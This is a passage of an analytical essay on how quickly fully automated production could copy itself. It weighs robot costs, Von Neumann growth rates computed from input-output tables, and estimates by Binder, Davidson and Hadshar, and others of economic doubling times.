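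Prices for humanoid robots are also hard to compare. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500. Tesla reportedly aims to sell the full-sized Optimus for $20,000, and Rivière and Denain put Figure's robot at $130,000. Sales figures give a better idea of what buyers pay. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and took in about $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 per robot, or somewhat less if some of the revenue came from other products.

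Ordinary industrial robots cost about the same. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values a year's installations at $16.7 billion, and IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* counts 542,000 robots installed in 2024. If both figures refer to the same year, the average price is also about $31,000. Makers already sell robots for close to Binder's assumed price of $30,000, but not yet robots that can replace a worker.

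Brooks doubts that prices will fall very far. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying machines that move real loads can't shrink as chips did and might at best become four times cheaper. But a fourfold cut would bring even Figure's robot down to $32,500.

### Specialised machines

Drexler thinks it is a mistake to imagine factories full of humanoids. In *Toward deep automation*, he calls them needlessly costly, clumsy and slow for mass production, and points out that simpler machines already perform most of the motions in a factory.

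He gives an example of a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A general-purpose robot performs them one after another. A line of 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion and passing the product on, finishes a product with every motion, so it makes as many products as 1,000 robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much as robots would for the same money.

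Such lines are expensive to design, and many of their parts are unique. Drexler therefore expects AI that designs machines to matter more than AI that controls robots. He cites a Chinese company whose chess-playing robot needed an arm that would have pushed the price to around $40,000. The company says AI-assisted engineering cut the cost to $1,000.

Someone still has to assemble the production lines. Drexler considers this one of the hardest tasks to automate but also one of the least important, because it doesn't happen often. That is true while factories mostly make consumer goods, but in exponential manufacturing most of the output is machinery, so the assembly of new lines never stops. Drexler answers that at such volumes it would become practical to mass-produce the production machines too, "relying on human labor when needed". This is a reasonable answer for an economy that still has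 workers to spare, but it leaves some of the work unautomated.

Even so, humanoids are useful for estimating costs. A capable humanoid could work in places built for people, so its cost can be compared with a wage. Firms would choose specialised machines only where these were cheaper, so the real cost of automation should be lower than the humanoid figure. Davidson and Hadshar expect many humanoids at first, because existing equipment suits human bodies, and more specialised machines later. The humanoid figure is a conservative estimate only if humanoids can do the work. If Brooks is right about hands, the cost of redesigning workplaces has to be added.

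### How soon a robot would pay for itself

Suppose that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so if the robot never stops, it does work worth $262,800 a year and earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This is Binder's estimate. The result changes considerably with less favourable assumptions:

| Price | Speed compared with a person | Hours a day | Value of work per year | Payback time |
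|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | same | 24 | $262,800 | 6 weeks |
| $30,000 | half | 24 | $131,400 | 12 weeks |
| $300,000 | same | 24 | $262,800 | 14 months |
| $300,000 | half | 24 | $131,400 | 27 months |
| $130,000 | a quarter | 20 | $54,750 | 28 months |

The last row uses the price of Figure's robot and its speed at sorting parcels. Many firms would accept a payback time of a little over two years, so robots need not be especially cheap or fast to be worth buying, but they do need to last. At half speed and $300,000, a robot has to work for 20,000 hours to pay for itself, and Brooks's complaint about jointed fingers is that they wear out.

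This calculation leaves out electricity, repairs, computing and, most importantly, supervision. Two robots at half speed together produce $30 worth of work an hour. If they need one person at $30 an hour to supervise them, that wage uses up everything they earn, however little the robots cost. If one person can supervise 20 robots, the wage is a tenth of what they earn. Less reliable robots need more supervision, so a small rise in the success rate can be worth more than a large cut in the robots' price.

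A payback time of six weeks also does not mean that the number of robots could double every six weeks. The calculation values their work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful. It covers only the price of the robot, not the machines, buildings and power supply that each additional robot needs in order to work.

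## How fast today's industry could copy itself

The third premise is that a production system without people would copy itself quickly. This depends on how long the whole system of robots, factories, mines and power plants takes to produce as much equipment as it already has.

Von Neumann, who also described a self-copying machine, found a way to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if all its output goes back into production. This maximum, called the Von Neumann growth rate, can be calculated for a real economy using Leontief's input-output tables.

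### The Von Neumann growth rate

A steelworks uses up ore and coal with every ton of steel it makes. It also needs furnaces and buildings, which wear out slowly. The input-output table records the ore and coal, and other statistics record the furnaces and how quickly they wear out.

If people consume nothing, everything an industry makes is used up in production, replaces worn-out capital or adds to capital. The Von Neumann growth rate is the rate of capital growth at which these three uses add up to the output of every industry.

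The smallest useful example has two goods, materials and machines. Making a unit of materials uses up 0.2 units of materials, and making a machine uses up 0.4 units. Producing one unit of materials a year ties up one machine, and producing one machine a year ties up 0.75 of a machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose that this economy makes 100 machines a year. They use up 40 units of materials, and the materials industry uses up a fifth of its own output, so it has to make 50 units in all (10 for itself and 40 for the machines). Materials output is thus half of machine output. The materials industry ties up 50 machines and the machine industry 75, which makes 125. Dividing the yearly output of machines by the stock gives

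*g* + 0.1 = 100 / 125 = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

so *g* is 0.7 a year, and output doubles in 0.99 years. Of the 100 new machines, 12.5 replace worn ones and 87.5 enlarge the stock.

With more than half a unit of materials per machine, materials would pile up unused, while with less, the machine industry would run short of them. An economy that starts with the wrong mix has to correct it before it can grow at the full rate.

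For many goods, the same balance becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. For each unit of an industry's output, table *A* gives the inputs it uses up, table *D* gives the capital it must replace each year, and table *B* gives the capital it must hold. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which applies to tables without negative numbers, guarantees that only one growth rate keeps all the industries in balance.

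A few changes to the two-good example show what the rate depends on:

| Change to the example | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Machines run twice as many hours | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| New machines take half a year to install | 0.52 | 1.34 |
| Machines run twice as many hours and take half a year to install | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| People take half of the machines that would have enlarged the stock | 0.35 | 1.98 |

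Running the machines for twice as long more than doubles the growth rate, because in this example they wear out with age rather than use. A half-year wait to install machines cuts the slower growth rate by 26 per cent and the faster one by 39 per cent, because a faster-growing economy has a larger share of its machines waiting to be installed.

### The result for the United States

Binder applies this method to American data in the first part of *The AI industrial explosion*, which he revised on 9 May 2026. He uses government tables for 398 sectors and figures on the capital each industry holds. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year, and structures lose 2 to 4 per cent. He adds the public roads, water systems and power utilities that private industry relies on, and sets household consumption to zero.

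He then replaces the workers with robots and computing. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock does the physical work of about four employees, so replacing each dollar of yearly wages for physical work requires about 10 cents' worth of robot. Each dollar of wages of any kind also requires about 5 cents' worth of data centre. In the model, each industry owns its robots and buys computing from data centres.

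The result depends heavily on how many hours the equipment runs. The Census Bureau asks American manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency if there were no limits on hours but plants still made realistic stops for maintenance. Binder uses their answers in his "emergency utilization" scenario. In his most extreme scenario, every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. The table shows the annual growth rate as he adds each complication to the ones above it.

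| Added assumption | Today's hours | Round-the-clock staffing | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing have a price | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Building and delivery take time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder thinks a robot economy would operate somewhere between the last two columns. If it reinvested everything, it would grow at 0.59 to 0.95 a year, and output would double every nine months to 1.2 years. With consumption, it would grow at 0.32 to 0.57 a year, and output would double every 1.2 to 2.2 years. At today's hours, under the same assumptions, output would double every three years, still several times faster than in any rich country now.

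The right-hand column is probably the least realistic. Construction makes up almost a fifth of output in the fastest-growing mix. Construction firms now work about 40 hours a week, so cranes and excavators would have to do more than four times as much work, and they would presumably wear out sooner. Binder calculates that if wear rose in proportion to use, the free-labour rate would fall by about 9 percentage points in this column and 2.5 in the one before it.

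#### Expensive robots

At Binder's prices, labour costs reduce the growth rate only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.79 with round-the-clock staffing, because robots and data centres together make up 1.9 per cent of output. If both cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46, and doubling takes a year and a half instead of ten and a half months. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect the growth rate. This seems inconsistent with his table, in which the increase cuts the rate by about 40 per cent, although growth remains very fast by today's standards.

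The tenfold case is also not very pessimistic by 2026 standards. A $130,000 robot sorts parcels at a quarter of human speed, so matching one human worker takes four robots, which cost more than $500,000 in total, or about 17 times Binder's figure. Binder's calculation therefore applies to robots much better or cheaper than those now on sale.

#### Delays

Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders add materials gradually, so the average beam or pipe waits for about half the construction period. An average delay of six months therefore corresponds to a building that takes a year. Most factories today take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

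Growth would still be fast with much longer delays. With an average delay of two years for structures, which means four years of construction, and a little over a month for equipment, the rate with priced robots would fall from 0.79 to 0.48. In the third part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder gives each sector its own delays for construction, commissioning, production and transport, and gets 0.68. Some of these delays have physical limits, since concrete has to set and an advanced chip spends about 90 days in production. But he assumes that robots build at the fastest speeds yet demonstrated and that permits cause no delay.

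#### Consumption

For consumption, Binder uses a standard formula for how much a society should save, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

actual growth rate = (*g* − *ρ*) / *η*

The discount rate *ρ* measures how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later. The number *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Estimates of *η* range from about 1 to 2. Binder's results correspond to an *η* of about 1.5 and a *ρ* of about 0.1, so people would reinvest a little over half of what they could.

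The formula describes a single planner who weighs present against future consumption. Binder points out that competing countries and companies might reinvest far more, because those that consume less will soon have more factories. Owners might reinvest less, for example if voters demanded a large share of the output. Even a society that reinvested only a quarter of what it could would double its output in about three to five years at his rates.

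### Why growth is so slow today

The American economy takes over twenty years to double, even though existing factories make machines quickly relative to the number they contain. Diverting most of the output to other uses could explain the difference. In the two-good example, 125 machines produce 100 new ones a year. If people took 84 of the new machines for other purposes, 16 would remain. Of those, 12.5 would replace worn machines, and the other 3.5 would enlarge the stock by 2.8 per cent, close to the growth rate of a rich country in a good year.

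Actual economies behave much like this. According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Extra machines would have nobody to run them, so the number of machines can grow only as fast as the workforce, unless someone invents a way for each worker to run more of them. This is why long-run growth in standard economic theory depends on population and new ideas.

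Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth, because little of it makes the means of production. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output but would make up 17.1 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Primary metals would rise from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. Binder warns against taking these shares too literally, because prices would change along the way.

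The slow growth of the past century is weak evidence about growth under full automation, because it happened in economies where every new machine needed someone to run it.

### Other estimates of about a year

Binder says his result agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's note, a paper by the economist Robin Hanson, a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, and work by Epoch AI. These works use quite different methods, and some support his figure much more directly than others.

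Davidson and Hadshar made two rough estimates for Forethought. For the first, they compared the value American manufacturing added in 2022, $2.6 trillion, with the physical capital it used, $5.4 trillion. (They wrote "billions" in their note but must have meant trillions.) If manufacturers made only new capital at this rate, they would reproduce their stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, mainly because they expect better management by AI to make doubling two to four times as fast.

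Two years is too long for a doubling time, because new factories would start producing before then. Continuous compounding at 2.6 / 5.4, or 0.48 a year, gives a doubling time of 1.4 years, before allowing for wear. But the estimate also assumes that mines and power plants need no more capital per dollar of value than factories do. Binder's input-output method avoids this assumption by including the whole supply chain.

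Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts from wages. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot would do six times as much work, because it would work day and night and be twice as productive as the average worker. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. They then correct for the cost of new factories. A robot's price today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because owners spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the factory had to pay for itself within one year, this part of the price would rise tenfold. Allowing for this and for the extra cost of building quickly raises the estimate to one to two years. Subtracting the cost of the human mental work that goes into making a robot lowers it to a year or less. They put less weight on this estimate, which is sensible because many of its steps rely on judgement.

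The other works reason about whole economies. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) uses a simple growth model in which machines first make human workers more productive and later replace them. In a message announcing an earlier version, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), Hanson wrote that growth rates "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more". Ten times today's 3 per cent is 30 per cent a year, which would double the economy every 2.3 years. Doubling every year would need a rate 23 times today's, so Hanson's statement is compatible with Binder's result but also with slower growth.

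*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews existing theories of AI and growth. It helps explain why full automation changes growth so much, but it does not separately measure how fast factories can copy themselves. Its inclusion on Binder's list therefore shows agreement about the mechanism more than about the speed.

The Epoch AI work that Binder refers to is apparently GATE, a model that links spending on chips and research to automation, and automation to growth. The world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027 in GATE's default scenario, according to *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*, a podcast in which two economists discuss the model. At that rate, output would double in a little over three years. GATE's figure is meant to predict growth in a particular year from a partly automated economy, while Binder's is the maximum he calculates for a fully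 automated one.

| Estimate | Method | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI industrial explosion* | Input-output tables, all output reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| Forethought, from capital | Manufacturing capital and value added | About 2 years, adjusted to 1 year or less |
| Forethought, from wages | Wages and robot prices | 5 months, adjusted to 1 year or less |
| Hanson | Growth model | About 2.3 years for a tenfold rise from 3 per cent |
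| GATE | Model of AI investment and automation | About 3.3 years at the predicted 2027 rate |

The two estimates that agree most closely are also the least independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his collaborator Constantin Arnscheidt with the idea of comparing value added with capital, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Both estimates use American government statistics. However, they reach a year for different reasons. Binder mostly gets there by running existing equipment for longer, without better technology, while Davidson and Hadshar rely on better management. If neither happened, Davidson and Hadshar's estimate would be 0.48 a year before accounting for wear, and Binder's would be 0.61 after accounting for it, a wider gap than the one between their headline estimates.

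Hanson's model was developed decades earlier and independently of this group, but it is too general to show whether doubling would take one year or three. A reader who commented on the third part of *The AI industrial explosion* provides a more independent check. The reader had made a much cruder estimate for a machine shop that duplicates its own equipment, with people running it, and also found that its capital would double in about a year. The similar result is encouraging, though a machine shop is a small part of what an economy has to copy.

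### How far to trust the input-output method

The method has worked for an economy that ran on human labour and grew at ordinary rates. Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Nobody has been able to test the method on an economy that doubles every year.

#### Fixed proportions

In Binder's main calculation, every industry uses inputs and capital in the same proportions as in 2017. Real firms change their methods when prices change, and full automation would change prices enormously. Binder estimates that robots and computing would replace workers for about 8 per cent of their present wage.

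This assumption tends to make his estimate too low, because an economy free to change its methods can always keep the old ones if they are best. In the third part of *The AI industrial explosion*, he estimates the effect of this freedom. Removing offices, drivers' cabs, payroll departments and other things that exist only for human workers raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Adding better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and methods that use more labour and less capital raises it to between 1.28 and 1.41.

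Binder also calculates the rate from older American tables, and finds that it has more than halved since 1947. Firms became far more productive over that time, mostly by buying machines to save labour, which raised the output of each worker but also the capital needed for each unit of output. In Binder's illustration, a 1947 steelworks with fifty workers and fewer machines would suit a robot economy better than a 2017 works with five workers and far more machines. When he lets each of 97 kinds of goods use the best method from any of five years, and also applies most of his other changes, the rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year. His central estimate with existing or older methods is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

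These higher figures are much less certain than the first ones. Binder is most confident about the effect of removing what exists only for human workers. His limits on how cheaply each type of equipment could be built are estimates from the AI model Claude, with no measurements behind them. For the effect of cheap labour, he extrapolates from studies of small wage changes to a fall of over 90 per cent.

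Assuming fixed proportions can also make growth look too easy. The equations treat the thousandth steelworks as no harder to build or supply than the first, which is wrong if good sites, rich ores or cheap fuels run out. Binder adjusts for ores and fuels separately. A power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years because the makers have so many orders. Binder leaves this wait out of the steady-growth calculation on the grounds that it isn't production time. That is right for an economy in balance, where transformer makers expand along with everyone else, but anyone trying to start such an economy would have to join the queue first.

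#### Money and physical quantities

Although the tables record dollars rather than physical quantities such as tons of steel or kilowatt-hours of electricity, a change in prices alone need not change the growth rate. If machines in the two-good example became three times as expensive, making a dollar's worth of materials would take three times as many dollars of machines, but making a dollar's worth of machines would use only a third as much material. The two changes cancel out, so the growth rate stays at 0.7.

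The cancellation works only if each row of the table stands for a single good. A real sector sells many goods, and a fast-growing economy would buy a different mix of them than today's buyers do. For example, the machinery sector might have to make far more machine tools and far fewer lawnmowers, so its average recipe could overstate or understate the inputs it would need. Averaging can also hide a scarce machine, such as the equipment for making advanced chips, inside a large sector.

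Accounting can also distort the data. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 countries using tables from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Ireland comes out at 1.14 a year, about twice the average, because multinational companies report profits there that its factories did not earn. He also distrusts the British figure of 0.92. The other 16 countries range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The result clearly doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the United States, but doubling times ranging from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany suggest that it is quite uncertain even before robots are taken into account. Binder found no reliable data for China, the largest manufacturer, but expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour.

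#### Old data and unreviewed work

American statisticians survey businesses in detail every five years and then take years to assemble the results, so the newest full tables cover 2017. If the Von Neumann growth rate has kept falling at its average pace since 1947, it would now be about a tenth lower than in 2017, which is a small error compared with the others. The tables also predate the boom in AI data centres, which Binder adds as a separate sector.

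*The AI industrial explosion* has not been peer reviewed. Binder published it as a series of forum posts, and acknowledges that he wrote the appendices, which contain the details of the method, with heavy help from Claude. There are small inconsistencies. For example, the first part gives a rate of 0.66 for one pair of delays, and the third part gives 0.63 for what appear to be the same delays. These differences don't affect the conclusion, but they are a reason not to rely on the second decimal place. The underlying statistics are public, so another economist could repeat the calculation, which would be more informative than a further estimate from the same circle.

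None of these weaknesses seems large enough to bring the rate down from 0.59 a year to an ordinary 0.03. For that, the true capital requirements would have to be many times higher than the recorded ones. But the recorded figures could easily be too low by a factor of two or three, and combined with high consumption, an error of that size could lengthen the doubling time to five years or more.

### From possible to likely

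None of this shows how likely an industrial explosion is, as Vasco Grilo objected when he reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder in September 2026. Binder does not appear to have replied directly. An article Binder published a few weeks earlier partly answers the objection, giving reasons to expect that capable AI could run robots and that governments would struggle to restrain such profitable growth. But Binder gives no probability for either, and says nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

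The calculation still weakens the argument that an industrial explosion is unlikely because factories take too long to reproduce themselves.

Economic statistics give some idea of how far the world is from Binder's starting point. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve signs of rapid growth driven by AI. One is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. A share of 100 per cent would mean that the supply chain ran without paid human labour. In mid-2026, the highest share for any American industry was flat and below its level earlier in the century, and the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly. Some other signs, such as capital's share of income in the whole economy, were rising, but the lab saw no decisive evidence of a takeoff. These figures are weak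 evidence of what AI might do in ten years, but they show that full automation had not begun to appear in the supply chains that would have to copy themselves.

Demand might also limit growth. A reader of the first part of *The AI industrial explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day, and argued that as long as people stay in control, the economy can grow only as fast as they want more things. Others replied that factory owners might want weapons or vast ideological projects, and that demand for these has no natural limit. The reader answered that these were special scenarios, not the normal continuation of economic growth.

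Ordinary consumer demand could support a fair amount of growth before this disagreement mattered. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least 3.3 doublings. Growth beyond that would need new consumer wants, or owners who valued productive capacity for its own sake or for the power it might bring.

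## How long the change-over would take, and whether growth would speed up

No country today has the mix of industries that the fastest growth requires. In the United States, machinery alone would have to double its share of output about four times. Restaurants and clinics can't make lathes, and the few factories that can are busy supplying today's customers. Even with perfect robots, a country would first have to build the factories that make machines.

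Binder, writing on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, distinguishes how fast an economy could grow with its current equipment from how fast it could grow with the same technology but equipment chosen for growth. The Von Neumann growth rate measures only the second.

### A small automated sector in a large economy

The second part of *The AI industrial explosion* begins with a simple model of the change-over. Investors set up a fully automated sector and send it a share *s* of national output *Y* every year. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital *K* grows at the rate *g* by its own efforts, and the investors add to it:

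d*K*/d*t* = *g* × *K* + *s* × *Y*

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is

*K*(*t*) = (*s* × *Y* / *g*) × (e^(*g* × *t*) − 1)

Let *v* be the capital needed for each unit of yearly output. The sector matches the rest of the economy when *K* reaches *v* × *Y*. If the rest has stood still, total output has then doubled, and the time this takes is

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *g* × *v* / *s*)

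The table uses a *v* of 3, roughly the ratio of capital to output in the United States.

| Share of national output invested | Years to double output, *g* = 0.6 | Years to double output, *g* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 22.7 |
| 0.01% | 16.3 | 30.4 |

Binder himself estimates that the change-over would take about five years if 13 per cent of output were invested and about twelve if 0.1 per cent were. He treats 13 per cent as a rough maximum because that is the share Americans now spend on structures, equipment and housing, and most of the remaining output would be useless to the automated sector. Because the time depends on the logarithm of *s*, the share invested, investing a tenth as much adds only 3.8 years when *g* is 0.6.

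These times are probably a little too long, because Binder uses the capital ratio of the whole economy, which includes housing. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its output must produce at least 0.6 units a year per unit of capital, so its capital ratio, *v*, can't exceed about 1.7. With that value, the doubling takes 3.6 years at 13 per cent and 11.5 at 0.1 per cent.

An actor with few resources would therefore start years behind, but under the formula it could still build such a sector. In an economy of $30 trillion, about the size of the American one, 0.01 per cent is $3 billion a year, which a large company could afford. Early investment also matters far more than later investment. With *g* at 0.6, about 70 per cent of the sector's eventual capital grows from what investors put in during the first two years. If they stopped investing then, the doubling would be delayed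 by only about seven months.

However, the formula assumes that $3 billion buys a small copy of the entire supply chain, and nobody can buy a ten-thousandth of a chip plant. A small actor would therefore still depend on its suppliers long after it no longer needed investors. The model also leaves out rivals. A rival that invested ten times as much from the same date would always have ten times the capital.

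### The change-over industry by industry

Binder's more realistic model divides the American economy into 71 sectors, each limited by the capital it already has. A planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to add more. Consumption and foreign trade stay as they are today.

Whatever product the planner ultimately wants, the best plan over a long enough period is to move to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay there, and switch to the desired product only near the end. This result is called the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey similarly takes the motorway even when neither end of the trip is on it.

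Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of them now. Energy grows the slowest of the important sectors. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare capacity to redirect, and power plants need a lot of capital. Every industry uses energy, so Binder takes energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

| Conditions | Years until energy output is 2 times today's | Years until it is 4 times today's |
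|---|---|---|
| Today's working hours, no delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Round-the-clock staffing, no delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Round-the-clock, half-year delay, up to 50% of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Round-the-clock, half-year delay, up to 30% invested | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Round-the-clock, one-year delay, up to 30% invested | 6.7 | over 10 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. In his central case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes only 2.3 because by then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix. The doubling time falls less when people save less.

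A half-year wait between paying for new capital and using it adds about 1.7 years to the first doubling, presumably because the waits happen one after another. The machine works must open before it can equip the turbine factory, which must open before anyone can install the turbines.

Reducing consumption, however, helps little. With a half-year delay, a society that invested as much as it could would double its energy output only about two months sooner than one that invested half, because there is a limit to how fast machine makers can expand, however much their customers will pay. A government would therefore gain little in the first few years by impoverishing its people.

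Reusing parts of the old economy would not help much either. Binder let his planner dismantle any of the country's roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment and reuse the components. This saved a few months at most, even if nothing was lost in the process. Most of that capital makes things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories. Davidson and Hadshar are more hopeful in their note for Forethought. They expect existing factories to switch to robots and speed up the start. Both views can be right, since some existing capital, such as car plants, might be converted even if housing can't be.

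The model starts on the day when AI and robots can do everything, so it leaves out the trial and error at the first automated building sites and makes the change-over too fast. It also starts from today's economy, although companies would probably have built many more robots and data centres by then, which makes the change-over too slow. A more serious problem is that the model divides the economy into only 71 sectors. Binder has cited his work on the change-over as a reason to doubt that chips would delay growth, but a shortage of chip-making tools is even easier to miss with 71 sectors than with 398. Such a shortage would also do the most harm during the change-over, because suppliers would not yet have had time to expand.

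#### How many robots it would take

With round-the-clock staffing, Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. He assumes that one robot does the physical work of four employees, so 20 million robots could replace 80 million people. At $30,000 each, those robots would cost $600 billion, about 2 per cent of annual American output, so building them would be a smaller problem than building power plants.

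As a check, Binder cites a 2025 Epoch AI study of humanoid supply chains, which found that makers could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. The two estimates agree only loosely, because Epoch AI's is for yearly production by 2030, while Binder's 20 million is a running total that starts whenever full automation arrives.

Epoch AI's range looks demanding but not absurd given current production. If makers ship about 55,000 humanoids in 2026, production has to grow three- to fourfold every year to reach 5 to 15 million in 2030. It has recently grown almost that fast, though from a tiny base and mostly for uses outside factories. Epoch AI found that production of more established kinds of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, humanoid makers would produce only about 0.4 to 1.5 million in 2030.

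### People working under AI direction

Output could start rising before robots are ready. In the first of the three stages that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI systems direct human workers. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI system could watch the work and give advice in real time. Other systems would improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. This stage requires AI to get better only at mental work, so it could spread quickly if workers and regulators accepted it.

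They estimate a one-time gain of about tenfold. Workers would be twice as productive, organisations would be three times as productive, and there would be twice as many manual workers, as people who lose office jobs move to physical ones. These factors multiply to twelve, which they round down.

Each factor looks generous. The studies they cite find that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so a factor of two would raise the average worker to the top of that range. Some improvement beyond today's best workers is possible, but people tire, and machines set the pace of many jobs.

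The threefold gain from better organisation comes from comparing the top firms with the average. Some of that gap exists because top firms have better workers, whom the estimate has already counted. In the third part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder uses a much smaller figure. American plants at the 90th percentile produce about 50 per cent more per unit of input than the average plant. He attributes only about a third of that difference to things AI could fix, such as management and skills, and the rest to pricing, location and measurement error. That suggests a gain of perhaps 17 per cent.

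Doubling the number of manual workers would not double output unless they also had machines to use. The extra workers could run existing machines at night, but going by Binder's figures for round-the-clock staffing, the gain would probably be closer to 40 per cent. Multiplying this factor of 1.4 by the other two, 1.5 and 1.2, gives about 2.5 times the original output. That is still a very large increase by ordinary standards, but it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with 3.3 for a tenfold gain.

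The stage may matter more for who does the building. Robots in 2026 are weakest at assembly and construction, and people directed by AI could build the first robot factories and power plants while the robots improved. Anyone planning to automate everything would still depend on a large human workforce during those years.

### Redesigning production for machines

After the change-over, growth could still speed up without new inventions if the automated economy switched to production methods that suited it better. Binder's estimate of four to eight months per doubling assumes this switch.

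Faster growth would change which production methods are best, for example by making durability less valuable. In an economy that doubles every year, total capital grows about a billionfold in 30 years. A machine built to last that long would be a negligible part of the economy for nearly all its life, so it would be better to build several cheap ones that wear out quickly. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder says that cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy.

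He estimates how much older production methods would help by imagining the American economies of several past years as islands that trade goods such as electricity and aluminium. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, and it ships them to the others. Most heavy industrial goods then come from the oldest islands, and most machinery comes from the 1987 island. If the islands trade only goods that statisticians can compare in physical units, and each island drops what exists only for human workers, the growth rate is 1.12 a year, a doubling time of a little over seven months. This estimate is better supported than his higher ones, which rely on comparing goods by their inflation-adjusted value.

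An automated economy would first have to build steelworks like those of 1947, so these methods would help more with later doublings than with the first.

The reader of *The AI industrial explosion* who estimated a one-year doubling time for a machine shop also proposed making everything smaller. The reader argued that most industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size, although ovens and electric motors are exceptions. By this estimate, a miniature machine shop could double its capital in about five weeks. Goods at that scale would weigh 1/125 as much and have few uses, but the small machines could multiply first and build full-sized ones later. The reader has not built such a shop, and the estimate depends heavily on how many processes speed up this way.

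#### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

Suppose that each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, which start working after a delay of *L* years. The growth rate then satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*g* × *L*)

With a short delay, *g* is nearly equal to *a*. With a long one, making capital more productive helps less and less:

| New capital per unit of capital per year (*a*) | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a half-year delay |
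|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 14 months |
| 1.6 | 5 months | 8.5 months |
| 3.2 | 2.6 months | 5.5 months |
| 16 | 2 weeks | 2.6 months |

A twentyfold rise in productivity makes growth only 5.4 times as fast if construction still takes as long as before. Very rapid growth therefore requires faster construction as well as cheaper machines.

### Whether experience would keep speeding growth up

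Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. In the experience curve, this means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots and other machines become twice as easy to make, the same capacity can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

In the studies Davidson and Hadshar collected, costs halve after about 3 doublings of production for the economy as a whole, 1 to 2.5 for hardware, and 2 to 10 for energy. Computer chips are an exception, at 0.2 doublings. The figure for robots is 1, but it comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times for each doubling of the growth rate.

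If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. Capacity multiplies by 512 in 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 years. At a constant rate, this would take nine years.

| Doublings of the stock needed to double the growth rate | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|
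| 1 | 2 years |
| 3 | 5.25 years |
| 5 | 7 years |
| 10 | 9 years |

The last row is outside their range but within the historical range for energy, the sector that is slowest to double in Binder's model.

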